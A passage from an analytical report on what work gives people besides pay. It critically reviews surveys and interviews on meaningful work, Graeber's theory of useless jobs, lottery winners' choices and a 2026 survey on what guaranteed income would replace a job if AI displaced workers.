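De Schouwer and colleagues conclude that social impact is the most effective source of meaning. Its effect is the most precisely estimated of the larger ones, but the interval for autonomy is so wide that autonomy could matter more. The estimate for competence is too uncertain to support their view that it matters least. When they compared different workers with one another, as most studies do, the estimate for social impact was higher (0.61) and the estimate for autonomy lower (0.14) than when they compared workers with themselves. Studies that ask each person once may therefore underrate autonomy.

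The measure of meaning included a question about whether work felt useful. This overlaps with feeling that one's work helps society, which may explain some of the link between that feeling and meaning. De Schouwer and colleagues replaced the question with one about having goals to aspire to, and the results hardly changed. Temporary moods are harder to rule out. Only a tenth of the workers changed employer during the study, and many who kept the same employer and supervisor still gave different answers from one round to the next. Their tasks or colleagues may have changed, or they may have answered one survey in a bad week.

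The inputs may also partly substitute for one another. In the model, the effect of social impact is about 0.56 for a worker one standard deviation below average on all three other inputs, 0.44 for a worker who is average on them, and 0.31 for one who is one standard deviation above. If the inputs do substitute, a warehouse worker with a strict supervisor and little variety would gain more from seeing whom the work helps than an architect would. But the drop of 0.13 per standard deviation is the sum of three estimates, none of which is clearly different from zero, so this is only suggestive.

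De Schouwer and colleagues then sorted workers into three groups by how their sense of meaning varied with the inputs. The highest-paid group earned about $61,000 a year on average and the lowest-paid about $38,000. Social impact was the strongest input in both, with an effect of 0.55 in the highest-paid group and 0.60 in the lowest-paid. This suggests that helping others gives meaning to low-paid workers as well as to better-paid ones. Production, transportation and food service were among the occupations that scored lowest on social impact and the other inputs, so many workers in these jobs may want meaning and not get it.

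The near-zero link between pay and meaning could hide a trade-off, because highly productive workers can get jobs that offer more of both. De Schouwer and colleagues adjusted for this by using education as an indicator of productivity. Among equally productive workers, one standard deviation more meaning was associated with $214 less pay a month, or 4.7% of earnings. The adjustment assumes that education is unrelated to how much people want meaning from work. Pew's results cast doubt on that, since graduates were more likely to mention work as a source of meaning in their lives. But the estimate is similar to the result of an experiment in which participants in the same survey chose between hypothetical jobs and were willing to give up about 3.6% of pay for social impact.

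These figures measure how much pay people who already have a job would give up for somewhat more meaningful work. Workers who would not take a 5% pay cut for a more meaningful job might still need much more than their wage to make up for having no job.

### How people outside the professions describe work

Long interviews can help show what people mean by the answers they choose in polls. Strauss began interviewing unemployed people in southern California in 2011, when more than 12% of the area's workforce was out of work. She and her assistant, Claudia Castañeda, spoke to 64 people. Strauss told Alma Gottlieb in *What about Work?* (2025) that she found her interviewees at job fairs, career counseling sessions and support groups, and deliberately included people ranging from warehouse workers to corporate managers. People who go to job fairs want jobs, so her sample probably includes few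 who were happy to be without one.

Carl Mathews, a security guard, would count as a transactional worker in any poll. He said "Work is work" and that his job was "not my life, it doesn't define me". Yet he had loved a job as an airport custodian, where he and his colleagues passed the time with cards, dice and dominoes. Ginger Thi, a secretary, called office work "doing death for nine and a half hours" for money, but then said she always found something creative in it and made the day enjoyable. Nineteen of the 64 workers described at least one of their jobs as fun, including driving a delivery truck and entering data in spreadsheets.

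Strauss told Carrie Lane (2024) that people "work primarily to earn an income". But most of Strauss's interviewees had also held jobs with what she calls small work pleasures, such as tasks they were good at, pleasant surroundings and colleagues to talk to. Many had found these in what she calls a good-enough occupation, one that suited them reasonably well without being a passion.

Katarina Spelling had wanted to be a singer and took a part-time job in an accounting office for the money. She came to like the number puzzles, the jokes with her colleagues and the feeling that other adults needed her. Two years later she was looking after a toddler and volunteering a lot for her church, but she said neither gave her what the office did. Hers is only one case, but it suggests that family and community may not easily replace a job, even one with little status.

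For others, work had few rewards besides the wage. A Venezuelan beautician who could not use her license in the United States cleaned houses for nearly twenty years, which she called "to enslave myself". Beauty work "wouldn't be a job", she said, because she would do it for pleasure. Her complaint was partly about lack of choice, which is also linked to wellbeing in larger surveys. Diego-Rosell, in *Work Enjoyment Strongly Linked to Overall Wellbeing*, analyzed Gallup data from 2020 to 2025 and found that American workers with many choices in the type of work they could do rated their lives 0.45 points higher out of 10, after adjusting for income and other differences. Workers who enjoyed their daily work rated their lives higher than those who did not by almost the same amount.

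The interviews also contain examples of projection, some by the researchers. When Castañeda asked Luis Segura, a gardener who had grown up on a Mexican farm, about his ideal job, he said cutting grass and trees, because that was what he knew. She took this to mean that he had always liked working on the land, but he replied that there had been nothing else to do. Strauss, who loves her own job, found it hard to hear Jake Taylor, a 22-year-old veteran, plan a career in hydraulics that he did not want. She asked whether anything excited him more, and he told her that "work is work". Two years later, after learning that the government would pay for college, he was training as a nurse and called it "the perfect job for me". Strauss was right that Taylor would prefer exciting work if he could get it, though she had been wrong to expect everyone to look for it.

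Strauss distinguishes two work ethics among her interviewees. People with a living-to-work ethic willingly worked long hours and made their job central to their identity. Those with what she calls a diligent 9-to-5 ethic took pride in working hard but were glad to go home. The living-to-work ethic was more common among managers, professionals and business owners, and the 9-to-5 ethic among hourly workers, though there were many exceptions. American law encourages this difference, because employers must pay most hourly workers extra for overtime but can ask salaried managers to work longer without extra pay.

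Strauss found that among people who had lost their jobs, those who had lived to work were more likely to say they appreciated the break, while those with a 9-to-5 ethic missed the daily routine. Someone who believes that professionals have the most to lose would expect the opposite. Lisa Rose, a former vice president of a nonprofit who had spent about 85% of her time on work, called her layoff "the best thing that ever happened to me". Strauss acknowledges that such people may have been making the best of a bad situation, and they had also been working very long hours. But if the pattern holds more widely, we can't reliably predict how much people will miss a job from how central it is to their identity.

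## How many workers think their jobs are useless

The anthropologist David Graeber argued that more than a third of workers in rich countries have jobs that do nobody any good, and know it. Other researchers have put the share as low as one in twenty, largely because they asked different questions and counted the answers differently. The share matters for automation policy because workers who believe their job is useless might seem to have only their pay to lose.

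### Graeber's theory

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would cut the working week to fifteen hours by the end of the century. Graeber thought machines had taken over enough farm, factory and domestic work to make this possible, but that pointless jobs in administration, finance, corporate law and public relations had filled the spare time. He made this argument in a 2013 essay for the radical magazine *Strike!*, which he reprinted and expanded in *Bullshit Jobs* (Graeber, 2018).

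Graeber defines a bullshit job as paid work "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the person doing it cannot justify it, though she feels obliged to pretend otherwise. He leaves the judgment to the worker because he thought that nobody can measure social value objectively and that the worker usually knows best. A badly paid cleaning job therefore doesn't count if the cleaner can see that the office needs cleaning, whereas a well-paid legal job does if the lawyer privately thinks nobody would miss it.

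Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?* summarizes the five types of useless job that Graeber described. Flunkies, such as some administrative assistants, are there to make someone else feel important. Goons, such as lobbyists and telemarketers, deceive people on their employer's behalf. Duct tapers, such as some customer service staff, patch up problems that nobody fixes properly. Box tickers produce useless reports and surveys, and taskmasters are managers who give other people useless work. One box ticker, Hannibal, charged a drug company about £12,000 for a two-page report that the company never used because the meeting it was for ran out of time.

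In 2015, after someone replaced advertisements on London Underground trains with quotations from Graeber's essay, YouGov asked working British adults whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Thirty-seven percent said no, 50% said yes, and 13% were unsure. Graeber had guessed that about 20% of jobs were useless, so he took the result as overwhelming confirmation.

Graeber's estimate went well beyond the 37% of workers who considered their own jobs useless. He also counted useful jobs that exist only to support useless ones, such as guarding the offices of a public relations firm. He assumed that these made up 37% of the remaining jobs and concluded that slightly over half of all work was useless, though the sum comes to 60%. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021) object in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* that this breaks his own rule that workers know best whether their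 jobs are useful. A guard who considers his job useless is already among the 37%, and Graeber has no grounds for adding one who considers it useful.

Graeber also claimed that the share of workers who consider their jobs bullshit was rising rapidly. In his account, finance now makes money by extracting wealth instead of producing it, and the people at the top spend some of that wealth on subordinates, much as feudal lords kept retainers. As evidence of the rise, he relied on a classification by Robert Taylor, a library scientist. Waiters, barbers, sales clerks and similar workers had made up about 20% of the workforce for more than a century, while "information" work such as administration, accounting and consulting had grown quickly since the 1950s. But those figures end around 1990, and they show only that office work grew. To show that more people had come to think their work useless,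 Graeber would have needed survey answers to the same question from at least two years.

Graeber's claims about occupations were also partly guesswork. He reasoned that practically no nurses, bus drivers or street cleaners could have told YouGov that their job made no contribution, so most of the 37% had to be office workers. Yet in that poll, as Soffia and colleagues point out, manual and low-grade workers were more likely to say their job made no contribution than managerial, professional and clerical workers were. Many of Graeber's other examples came from people who had contacted him because they liked the essay, so those examples can show that useless jobs exist but not how common they are.

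### From 5% to 37%

In *Socially Useless Jobs*, Dur and van Lent tested the theory using responses from more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries. The responses came from four rounds of the International Social Survey Programme between 1989 and 2015, which asked people whether they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". They counted a job as socially useless if the worker disagreed or strongly disagreed. In 2015, 8% did, about 75% agreed, and 17% neither agreed nor disagreed.

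The share who disagreed was 6% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 6% again in 2005, so it did not rise steadily. It tended to be higher in recessions, perhaps because firms keep staff they have too little work for until business recovers. Some workers may therefore consider their job useless in a bad year and useful again a few years later.

Soffia and colleagues used the question about useful work in the European Working Conditions Survey, and counted a job as useless if an employee answered "rarely" or "never". Of 29,784 employees in the EU, which then included the UK, 4.8% gave one of those answers in 2015. The share had fallen from 7.2% in 2005. (Their text gives 7.8% for that year, but the numbers of workers in their results come to 7.2%.)

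The sociologist Simon Walo found a much higher figure in the United States, using the 2015 American Working Conditions Survey. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, he analyzed answers from 1,811 people in 21 types of job. They said how often their work made them feel they were doing useful work and having a positive impact on community and society, and 19% answered "never" or "rarely". Dur told Love that mentioning community and society may have set a higher standard than the European question, which didn't specify whom the work was useful to.

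These surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the effect of the question is easier to see in answers from British workers in the same year.

| Question in 2015 | Answer that counts as useless | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have the feeling of doing useful work? (UK and Ireland) | Rarely or never | 5.6% |
| Is your job useful to society? | Disagree or strongly disagree | 10% |
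| Is your job making a meaningful contribution to the world? | No | 37% |

The question about contributing to the world is the most demanding of the three. A bus driver who is sure his passengers need him could still answer no, but his job isn't "completely pointless" and so doesn't meet Graeber's definition. The European question fits that definition better.

YouGov also offered only "yes", "no" and "don't know" as answers, so people with mixed feelings had to choose yes or no, or say they were unsure. Its respondents answered online instead of face to face, which may have made doubts easier to admit.

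The estimates depend almost as much on the cut-off as on the wording of the question. When YouGov asked Britons in another poll how meaningful their job was, 26% said it lacked meaning, but only 9% called it "not meaningful at all". Dur and van Lent's 8% becomes 25% if it includes everyone who neither agreed nor disagreed. In the Skills and Employment Survey 2024, 5% of British workers rarely or never felt useful, but about a fifth felt useful only sometimes.

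"Sometimes" is the hardest answer to classify. Soffia and colleagues count workers who give it as finding their jobs useful, which seems right for a nurse who has slow days. But an accountant who spends two days a week on reports that nobody reads could give the same answer. About one in twenty is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of European employees who think their whole job is useless, but the share of working time that employees consider wasted is probably higher.

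Wording can't explain all the differences between surveys, though. Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless* reports that 24% of 480 American workers told YouGov that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, 13 points lower than in Britain. The sample is small, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When YouGov repeated the British poll in 2024 with 5,889 workers, the share was 33%, slightly lower than in 2015. None of the surveys that repeated a question supports Graeber's claim of a rapid increase.

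### Which workers doubt their jobs

The 2024 poll was large enough to compare industries. The table sets its results beside those of Soffia and colleagues.

| Industry | Rarely or never feel useful (EU, 2015) | Job makes no meaningful contribution to the world (Britain, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.6% | 13% |
| Education | 2.6% | 16% |
| Financial services | 4.9% | 53% |
| Retail and other commerce | 7.4% | 53% |
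| Hospitality | 7.7% | 50% |
| All workers | 4.8% | 33% |

The British shares are between six and eleven times as high, but health and education do best in both columns, and retail and hospitality do badly in both. The exception is finance, which is close to the average in the European data but joint worst in the British poll. Part of the reason may be that the European category covers 14% of all employees and so must include many people who don't work in banks or insurance. But finance workers may also be unusually likely to think their work is useful to someone, such as a client or an employer, without thinking it does the world any good.

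Dur and van Lent's results fit this explanation, since their question concerned society. The twenty occupations with the most doubters included finance managers, sales and marketing professionals, and sales and purchasing agents, at more than 14% each, as well as economists. They also included machine operators, assemblers and laborers, at close to 14%, although Graeber had expected manual workers to have few doubts. Managers were no more likely than other workers to consider their job useless. The share who did was 11% in business and 3% in the public sector, with almost no doubters among teachers, firefighters and police officers.

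On the European question, occupations ranked in nearly the reverse of Graeber's order. Among laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport, 15% rarely or never felt useful. The figure was 10% for refuse workers and others in elementary jobs, and 8% for cleaners, but only 2% for business and administration professionals and about 1% for legal, social and cultural professionals. Graeber, himself a professional, had in effect predicted how people in other occupations would answer a survey. He overestimated how useful manual workers feel, although the great majority of them do feel useful.

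Walo's study partly supports Graeber. The raw American figures look much like the European ones. The journalist Ginger Christ reports that the share of workers who considered their job socially useless ranged from 4.6% in education, training and libraries to 31.7% in transportation and material moving, which includes truck drivers and warehouse workers. Walo then compared workers with equally routine jobs, equal autonomy and equally good management. *Many people feel they work in pointless, meaningless jobs, research confirms* (Trueman, 2023) describes how this changed the ranking. People in sales and in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to consider their job useless. Managers were 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times. Of the occupations Graeber singled out, only law showed no clear difference. Walo told PsyPost (2023) that he had not expected to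 find Graeber's occupations together at the top of the list.

Both rankings can be correct because working conditions differ between occupations. In this invented example, most warehouse workers have routine jobs with poor managers, while most sales workers have better conditions.

| | Poor conditions | Good conditions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers who think their job useless | 28 of 80 (35%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
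| Sales workers who think their job useless | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Sales workers are more likely than warehouse workers to doubt that their jobs are useful, whether working conditions are good or poor. But doubt is more common among warehouse workers overall, because so many of them work under poor conditions.

A government that wants to know how many warehouse workers would lose a job they consider useful needs the raw figures. In Walo's data, roughly two-thirds of transport and warehouse workers did not call their job useless. The adjusted figures are more relevant to why people doubt their jobs are useful, but they also need careful interpretation. If packing boxes is routine by nature, comparing packers only with people in equally routine jobs removes part of the difference between packing and selling.

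### Useless work or bad management

Taking workers' answers at face value, as Graeber did, assumes that workers judge their own usefulness accurately. Graeber himself thought it would be catastrophic if garbage collectors vanished, yet nearly one in ten workers in the group that includes them rarely or never felt useful. It is hard to believe that so many of them judged correctly.

Soffia and colleagues propose that bad working conditions make useful work feel useless. They draw on Karl Marx's idea of alienation, according to which people need to develop their abilities and be recognized for them. A worker whose boss ignores her ideas and never notices what she does well can stop seeing the purpose of her job, no matter how much other people depend on it.

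To test this, they compared nearly 60 features of jobs with how often employees felt useful. Having a boss who respects you and being able to apply your own ideas had the strongest correlations, both about 0.32, followed by having a boss who supports your development and having enough time to do the work. These correlations are moderate. Each of the two strongest is associated with only about a tenth of the variation in how useful people feel, and those shares overlap.

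The correlations are also consistent with Graeber's theory. An employee who spends her days on pointless reports has little chance to use her own ideas, and may think badly of the boss who keeps asking for the reports. In that case the useless work would cause the bad relationship. Soffia and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

Dur and van Lent compared the quality of management in manufacturing across fourteen countries with the share of manufacturing workers who considered their job useless, and found no relationship. Soffia and colleagues reply that national averages are a poor substitute for asking people about their own boss. This seems right, since a country with good managers on average still has many bad ones, and fourteen countries are too few to reveal a modest effect. Dur and van Lent did find some support for another of Marx's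 ideas, that splitting work into small parts hides its purpose. Assemblers and machine operators were among the workers most likely to doubt that their jobs were useful.

Walo responds to the alienation theory by arguing that both explanations are true. His results confirm that poor working conditions make people doubt their work. But differences between occupations remained in sales, finance and management when he compared people with similar conditions, so he argues that conditions can't be the whole explanation. Soffia told Love that she was still reluctant to conclude that any occupation is inherently useless.

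Walo is more convincing on this point, to the extent that his measures capture working conditions. But he shows only that something about these occupations makes workers doubt that their jobs are useful, not that the jobs are useless. A sales agent may rarely see what customers do with the product, or may have absorbed the public's low opinion of sales.

Economists have tried to measure the usefulness of jobs independently of workers' opinions. Dur and van Lent cite a study by Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl that found that work in finance and law imposes costs on the rest of the economy. This is consistent with the doubts of finance workers in Walo's data. But lawyers in that data were not clearly more doubtful than other workers, and the European group that includes lawyers was among the most confident that their work was useful. Either the study is wrong about law or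 many lawyers misjudge their own work, and a survey of workers can't settle which jobs are useful in either case.

The two explanations point to different remedies. Soffia and colleagues want managers to listen to their staff, and unions to fight for this. Walo also suggests better working conditions, but adds that governments might restrict finance and aggressive selling, or introduce a basic income, as Graeber proposed. A basic income would let people leave a job they consider useless for either reason, but if the problem is a bad boss, many of them might prefer to keep the job under a better boss.

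### What doubts about a job imply for automation

Big Issue's *Millions of Brits think their jobs are 'meaningless'* reports that YouGov's 33% figure, an estimated 11 million workers, prompted new calls from campaigners for a four-day week. There may be good reasons for a shorter week, but the poll doesn't show that the country could do without these people's work. More than half of retail workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, even though shoppers depend on their work.

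Jobs that produce nothing may also be harder to automate than useful ones. If an executive employs an assistant to look important, cheaper software that answers the phone doesn't serve that purpose. Graeber thought that earlier automation had led to more pointless jobs instead of more leisure, and his theory implies that AI could do the same. Surveys since 1989 give little support to this prediction, because the share of workers who consider their job useless did not keep rising as technology advanced. However, these surveys measure workers' opinions, which may differ from what their jobs actually produce.

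Workers who doubt that their job is useful would not necessarily be glad to lose it. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 14% of all workers found their job fulfilling even though they thought it made no meaningful contribution. That is about four in ten of the workers who thought their job made no such contribution. In 2015, 53% of people with "meaningless" jobs said they were unlikely to change jobs in the next year, though some of them presumably had no better offer.

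Many people also care little about being useful to society. In Dur and van Lent's data for 2015, half the workers who considered their job socially useless did not think it important to have a useful one. Among workers who did think it important, those who considered their jobs useless were about half a point less satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who considered them useful, after adjusting for pay and other job features. The gap was roughly half as large among workers who did not think it important. Adjusting for wages left the gap almost unchanged, so pay did not seem to compensate people for useless work.

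People who feel useless at work tend to be unhappy. Soffia and colleagues found that British employees who rarely or never felt useful averaged 49 on a wellbeing index from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for the rest. Some of this gap may arise because depressed people underrate what they do. The comparison also leaves out people who have no job. A telemarketer who scores 49 might score much higher in work she believes in, but if she loses her job to AI and can't find another, her score could well fall further, since unemployment usually lowers wellbeing by more than the lost income can explain.

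## Who would leave work if their income were guaranteed

Since 1955, researchers have used the lottery question to find out what people get from work besides wages. They ask people whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. Most Americans say they would. Yet in a 2026 survey of four countries, about three-quarters of workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income no higher than their current pay. Both results can be true, because many people who would gladly leave their job still want to work.

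### The lottery question

Since 1973, the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, has asked workers whether they would continue to work if their income were guaranteed. According to the yearly counts in the GSS's *richwork*, 69% of those who answered in 1973 said they would. The share peaked at 77% in 1980 and was 72% in 2018, with no lasting decline over that period. It fell to 62% in 2021 and was 65% in 2024. The survey began to take some answers online in 2021, which may explain part of the fall.

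Gallup (2013) asked 1,039 American workers what they would do if they won $10 million. Two-thirds said they would continue to work and 31% said they would stop. In three earlier Gallup surveys, between 1997 and 2005, 39% to 44% said they would stop. Gallup suggested that the 2008 recession might have made people value their jobs more, or that inflation had made $10 million less impressive. Evidence from the GSS supports the second explanation more, because its question names no sum and the answers barely changed over the same years.

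In Gallup's survey, the share of workers who would stop working varied little with education. Workers with postgraduate degrees and those with no more than a high school diploma were the most likely to want to keep their current job, while people with some college or a bachelor's degree were more inclined to look for a different one. In Pew's survey, the least educated workers were far more likely than postgraduates to call their job just a way to get by, yet many of them would apparently keep working even if they didn't need the money.

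Paulsen (2008), in *Economically Forced to Work*, reviewed 22 surveys from 1955 to 2005 and argued that researchers had overestimated how committed people are to work. Most researchers had sorted the answers into "continue" and "stop", which grouped people who would stay in their current job with people who would resign and look for a better one. Paulsen wanted surveys to distinguish commitment to one's current job from commitment to having a job at all.

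In Gallup's figures, workers who would continue working preferred their current job to a new one by about two to one. Roughly 45% of all workers would therefore keep the same job, 22% would change jobs and 31% would stop working, so more than half would leave their current job. Workers who want a different job would lose little if AI took over their current one while other jobs were plentiful, but they could lose a lot if there were no other jobs.

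### What lottery winners do

People do not always do what they tell pollsters, so some researchers have studied lottery winners. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao analyzed mail survey answers from 117 people who had won the Ohio or Iowa lottery between 1985 and 1999. Their prizes averaged $3.6 million in 1999 dollars. Only 17 (15%) had stopped working altogether, while 63% still worked full-time for the same employer and 10% had started a business.

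The prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million, so some winners could not afford to stop working. Those who kept working had won $2.6 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for those who stopped. Winners of large prizes were more likely to keep working if they considered work central to their lives. This made no difference among winners of small prizes, presumably because they needed the wages either way. A 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million called the prize "just a bonus" that would not change his working habits.

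These results are shaky, because only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it. Arvey and colleagues also did not ask winners how important work was to them until after the win, in some cases many years after. A winner who has been retired for a decade may consider work less important than she once did.

Quit rates among winners varied across earlier studies by H. R. Kaplan, which Arvey and colleagues summarize. In one, nearly 80% of people who won $1 million quit, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000. In another, only 11% of winners quit. Kaplan also found that professionals, managers and craftsmen were more likely to stay in their jobs than laborers, machine operatives and sales workers, a class difference that does not appear in answers to Gallup's hypothetical question.

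The same prize replaces more years of pay for a laborer than for a manager. A $500,000 prize equals 25 years' pay for someone who earns $20,000 and five years' pay for someone who earns $100,000. The laborer could therefore be more likely to quit even if both liked their jobs equally, so this result is weaker support for the overrating claim than it appears.

The Belgian game Win for Life resembled a basic income because it paid winners €1,000 a month, tax free, for life. In 2004, 84 of its 189 winners filled in a questionnaire for Marx and Peeters's *An unconditional basic income and labor supply* (2008). In 66 of their households, at least one person of working age had a job at the time of the win. Someone had since stopped working in five of these households, but only one person, a 45-year-old nurse who wanted more time with her children, gave the prize as a reason. In four households,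 someone had cut their hours because of the prize. Many winners said the main effect of the money was that they worried less about the future.

The sample of winners is tiny, and €1,000 a month was not enough for most people to live on comfortably. The winners also kept the money whether or not they worked. Their behavior suggests that few people quit when they receive a modest income on top of their wages, but it can't show how many would leave if the income replaced their wages entirely.

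### Four motives for working

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, avoided both problems by offering workers a share of their salary on condition that they leave. The polling organization More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026. It covered 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, 7,106 of them in work. The Indian respondents came from an online panel and were far from typical of the country, since 77% were graduates.

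Before making the offers, Jacobs asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how important various things were to their working life. Jacobs used the answers to give each worker four scores, and took the highest as their main motive. Intrinsic workers (33%) rated purpose, learning and contributing to society highest; transactional workers (26%), pay and benefits; community workers (23%), belonging and meeting people; and status workers (17%), recognition from others.

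Motives hardly varied with income. Intrinsic workers made up 32% of those in low-income households, 33% in middle-income and 34% in high-income households. They were somewhat more common among professionals (38%) than service and sales workers (31%). If most people outside the professions worked only for the money, these gaps would be much wider.

However, the ratings record what people consider important in work, which may not be what their job gives them. A warehouse packer who wants a sense of purpose but doesn't find one counts as an intrinsic worker. The even spread across incomes is therefore good evidence that low-paid workers want more from work than money, but weaker evidence that they get it. Jacobs also points out that a job may shape a worker's motives. People in dull or insecure jobs may teach themselves to care only about the pay.

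The transactional share is probably too low as well. Nearly a third of the workers with an assigned motive had two or three scores tied for first place. Jacobs broke each tie in favor of the motive that fewer workers had rated that highly, so someone who gave top marks to both pay and purpose was often classed as an intrinsic worker. If every tie had involved pay and been broken in its favor, transactional workers would have made up 58% instead of 26%. Between 42% and 74% of these workers therefore rated something else above pay, which makes the paper's claim of "a majority" likely but not certain.

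The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Transactional workers made up 38% of the American sample and 19% of the Danish one, a difference Jacobs links to America's weaker safety net. The transactional score averages the importance people give to pay and to benefits such as healthcare and pensions. Danes may rate employer benefits as less important because the state provides healthcare, which would make them look less transactional even if they cared about wages as much as Americans do.

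### How much income would replace a job

Jacobs first offered workers a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary if they quit, with their benefits preserved. Workers who refused received higher offers, in steps of 10 points, up to 120%. A slight majority would have quit by the time the offer reached 80%, about 65% by 90%, and about 75% by 100%. Dissatisfaction does not explain this, since 81% of respondents said they were satisfied with their jobs.

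The remaining 20% refused every offer, including 120%. The share was 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners. It was 29% in the Indian sample and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

The lowest offer a worker accepts is an estimate of their reservation income. In Jacobs's model it has three parts:

reservation income = pay + value of what the job gives besides pay − value of what the worker would have instead

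Suppose Maria, the invented care worker, earns £25,000 a year. She would give up to £6,000 of it to keep the company of her colleagues and the feeling that the residents need her. If she left, she could sleep at night, see more of her children and look for day work, which together are worth £11,000 a year to her. Her reservation income is therefore £25,000 + £6,000 − £11,000 = £20,000, or 80% of her pay.

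A reservation income of 80% therefore means that, pay aside, Maria values her job at £5,000 less than the free time it takes. If a machine took over her work and the government kept paying her £25,000, she would lose the £6,000 worth of value she gets from the job itself, but would still be £5,000 better off overall by her own reckoning. Only people with a reservation income above 100% would need more than their full pay to make up for losing their jobs.

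The table gives the results for each motive. The first median leaves out everyone who refused all the offers, and the second includes them.

| Main motive | Median, those who accepted an offer | Median, all workers | Refused every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 80% | 90% | 23% |
| Community | 70% | 80% | 17% |
| Transactional | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Status | 60% | 70% | 17% |

The second median is the better guide, because the first excludes the people who are most attached to their jobs. But both are below 100% of current pay for every group, so even the typical intrinsic worker, who cares most about purpose and learning, would leave work for a guaranteed income lower than their current pay.

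This undermines the paper's main conclusion. Jacobs argues that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers but "could ultimately fail to compensate" them for what work gives besides money. By the paper's own measure, an income equal to full pay would more than compensate most workers in every group. It would fall short for about a quarter of workers, a minority that a government would be wrong to ignore.

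The paper reaches a stronger conclusion partly because it compares the amount intrinsic workers would accept to stop doing their jobs with the amount transactional workers would accept, instead of with their own pay. Its model suggests that intrinsic workers might demand more than their salary and that transactional workers would accept about their salary, but the typical worker in both groups would take less. The "premium" that Jacobs reports for intrinsic workers is therefore only the difference between the two groups, not an amount above salary.

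That difference is also smaller than the medians suggest. The offers rose in steps of 10 points, so a small difference between groups can move the median by a whole step. Among workers who accepted an offer, intrinsic workers required 78% of their salary on average and transactional workers 77%. After adjusting for income, occupation, age and other characteristics, Jacobs estimates the gap at 1.9 points, or about $1,100 a year for an American on $60,000. It rises to 5.8 points, or about $3,500, in a model that accounts for those who refused every offer. The motives and all the other characteristics together explain only about 5% of the variation in reservation income among those who accepted, so knowing why someone works does little to help predict how much they would require to leave.

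The average reservation income depends more than the median on how much the refusers would need to leave work. If all of them would leave for 130% of their salary, the average for all workers is 87% of salary. If they would need double their salary, the average is about 101%. The median is 80% in both cases. A government that paid every displaced worker their full salary could therefore leave most of them better off and still seriously harm a few.

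But few governments would pay that much. Marx and Peeters set a full basic income for Belgium at the level of social assistance, €613 a month. That is about half the €1,250 take-home pay of Carla, their hypothetical university employee, so it is below even the lowest of Jacobs's offers. Most workers who lost their jobs and received so little would be worse off, but for many the main reason would be the lost income.

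### Who refuses every offer

The refusals are the survey's best evidence for the underrating claim. Low earners refused about as often as high earners, and 17% of manual and service workers refused, compared with 21% of white-collar workers. If the workers meant their answers, it is wrong to assume that practically all manual and service workers, such as cleaners and drivers, would leave work for a guaranteed income.

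Some people who refused may have had reasons other than finding meaning in work. About a fifth of the refusers with an assigned motive were transactional workers, who rated pay and benefits above everything else. Their refusal is odd, since they would have received a 20% raise for not working. They may have doubted that the income was guaranteed, or felt that able adults ought to work.

Workers whom Jacobs could not assign to any motive were the most likely to refuse every offer. The paper's figures imply that 32% of them did, compared with 23% of intrinsic workers. Most of them had given all four motives the same score. Some probably did so because they love everything about their work. Others may have clicked the same answer all the way down the page, and if they then clicked "no" to every offer, their answers would look the same as a devoted worker's.

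The paper's appendix also includes answers from 1,128 people outside the workforce. Of these, 22% refused every offer, slightly more than among workers, even though they had no job to leave. They may have been thinking of a former job. But if people without jobs refuse as often as workers do, the 20% figure probably measures general feelings about work, or about being paid not to work, at least as much as attachment to a particular job.

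Some people may also refuse because they expect their pay to rise, which would make an income tied to their current salary a bad deal. Jacobs tested this by comparing age groups, since young workers have the most raises ahead of them. Among those who accepted an offer, workers under 30 had the lowest average reservation income (73%), and those aged 55 and over had the highest (78%). Expected raises are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though they may matter for some people.

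Intrinsic workers were more likely than transactional workers to stay in their jobs, and the gap was largest among professionals, technicians and managers. Among manual and elementary workers, it was too small to be clear. Purpose may matter as much to a laborer as to an architect, but the laborer's job seems less likely to provide enough of it to affect the decision to stay. This is one result that favors the overrating claim, but it does not extend to all low-paid work, because intrinsic workers in service and sales jobs and in low-income households were also more likely to stay than transactional workers in the same position.

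Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would leave work for a lower guaranteed income. Their reservation income was 2 to 4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the risk they perceived. Jacobs can't say which causes the other, and pessimistic people may both fear AI and expect little. But a worker who expects to lose her job in five years gives up only five years of it by leaving now, so a lifelong guarantee should look more attractive to her. If that is the reason, reservation incomes could fall as AI improves even if people care about work as much as before.

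### Leaving a job and leaving work

The surveys seem to disagree about how many people would leave until one separates the two kinds of leaving, as Paulsen proposed.

| Survey | What people would leave | Share who would |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, after winning $10 million | Work altogether | 31% |
| GSS, 2024, with enough money for life | Work altogether | 35% |
| Gallup, after winning $10 million | Their current job | about 53% |
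| Jacobs, for their full salary or less | Their current job | about 75% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows is probably due to money. A lottery winner who stays in her job earns wages on top of the prize. A worker who turns down an income equal to her salary to keep her job gains no money by refusing, so she has a reason to refuse only if she prefers the job to free time or expects it to pay more later.

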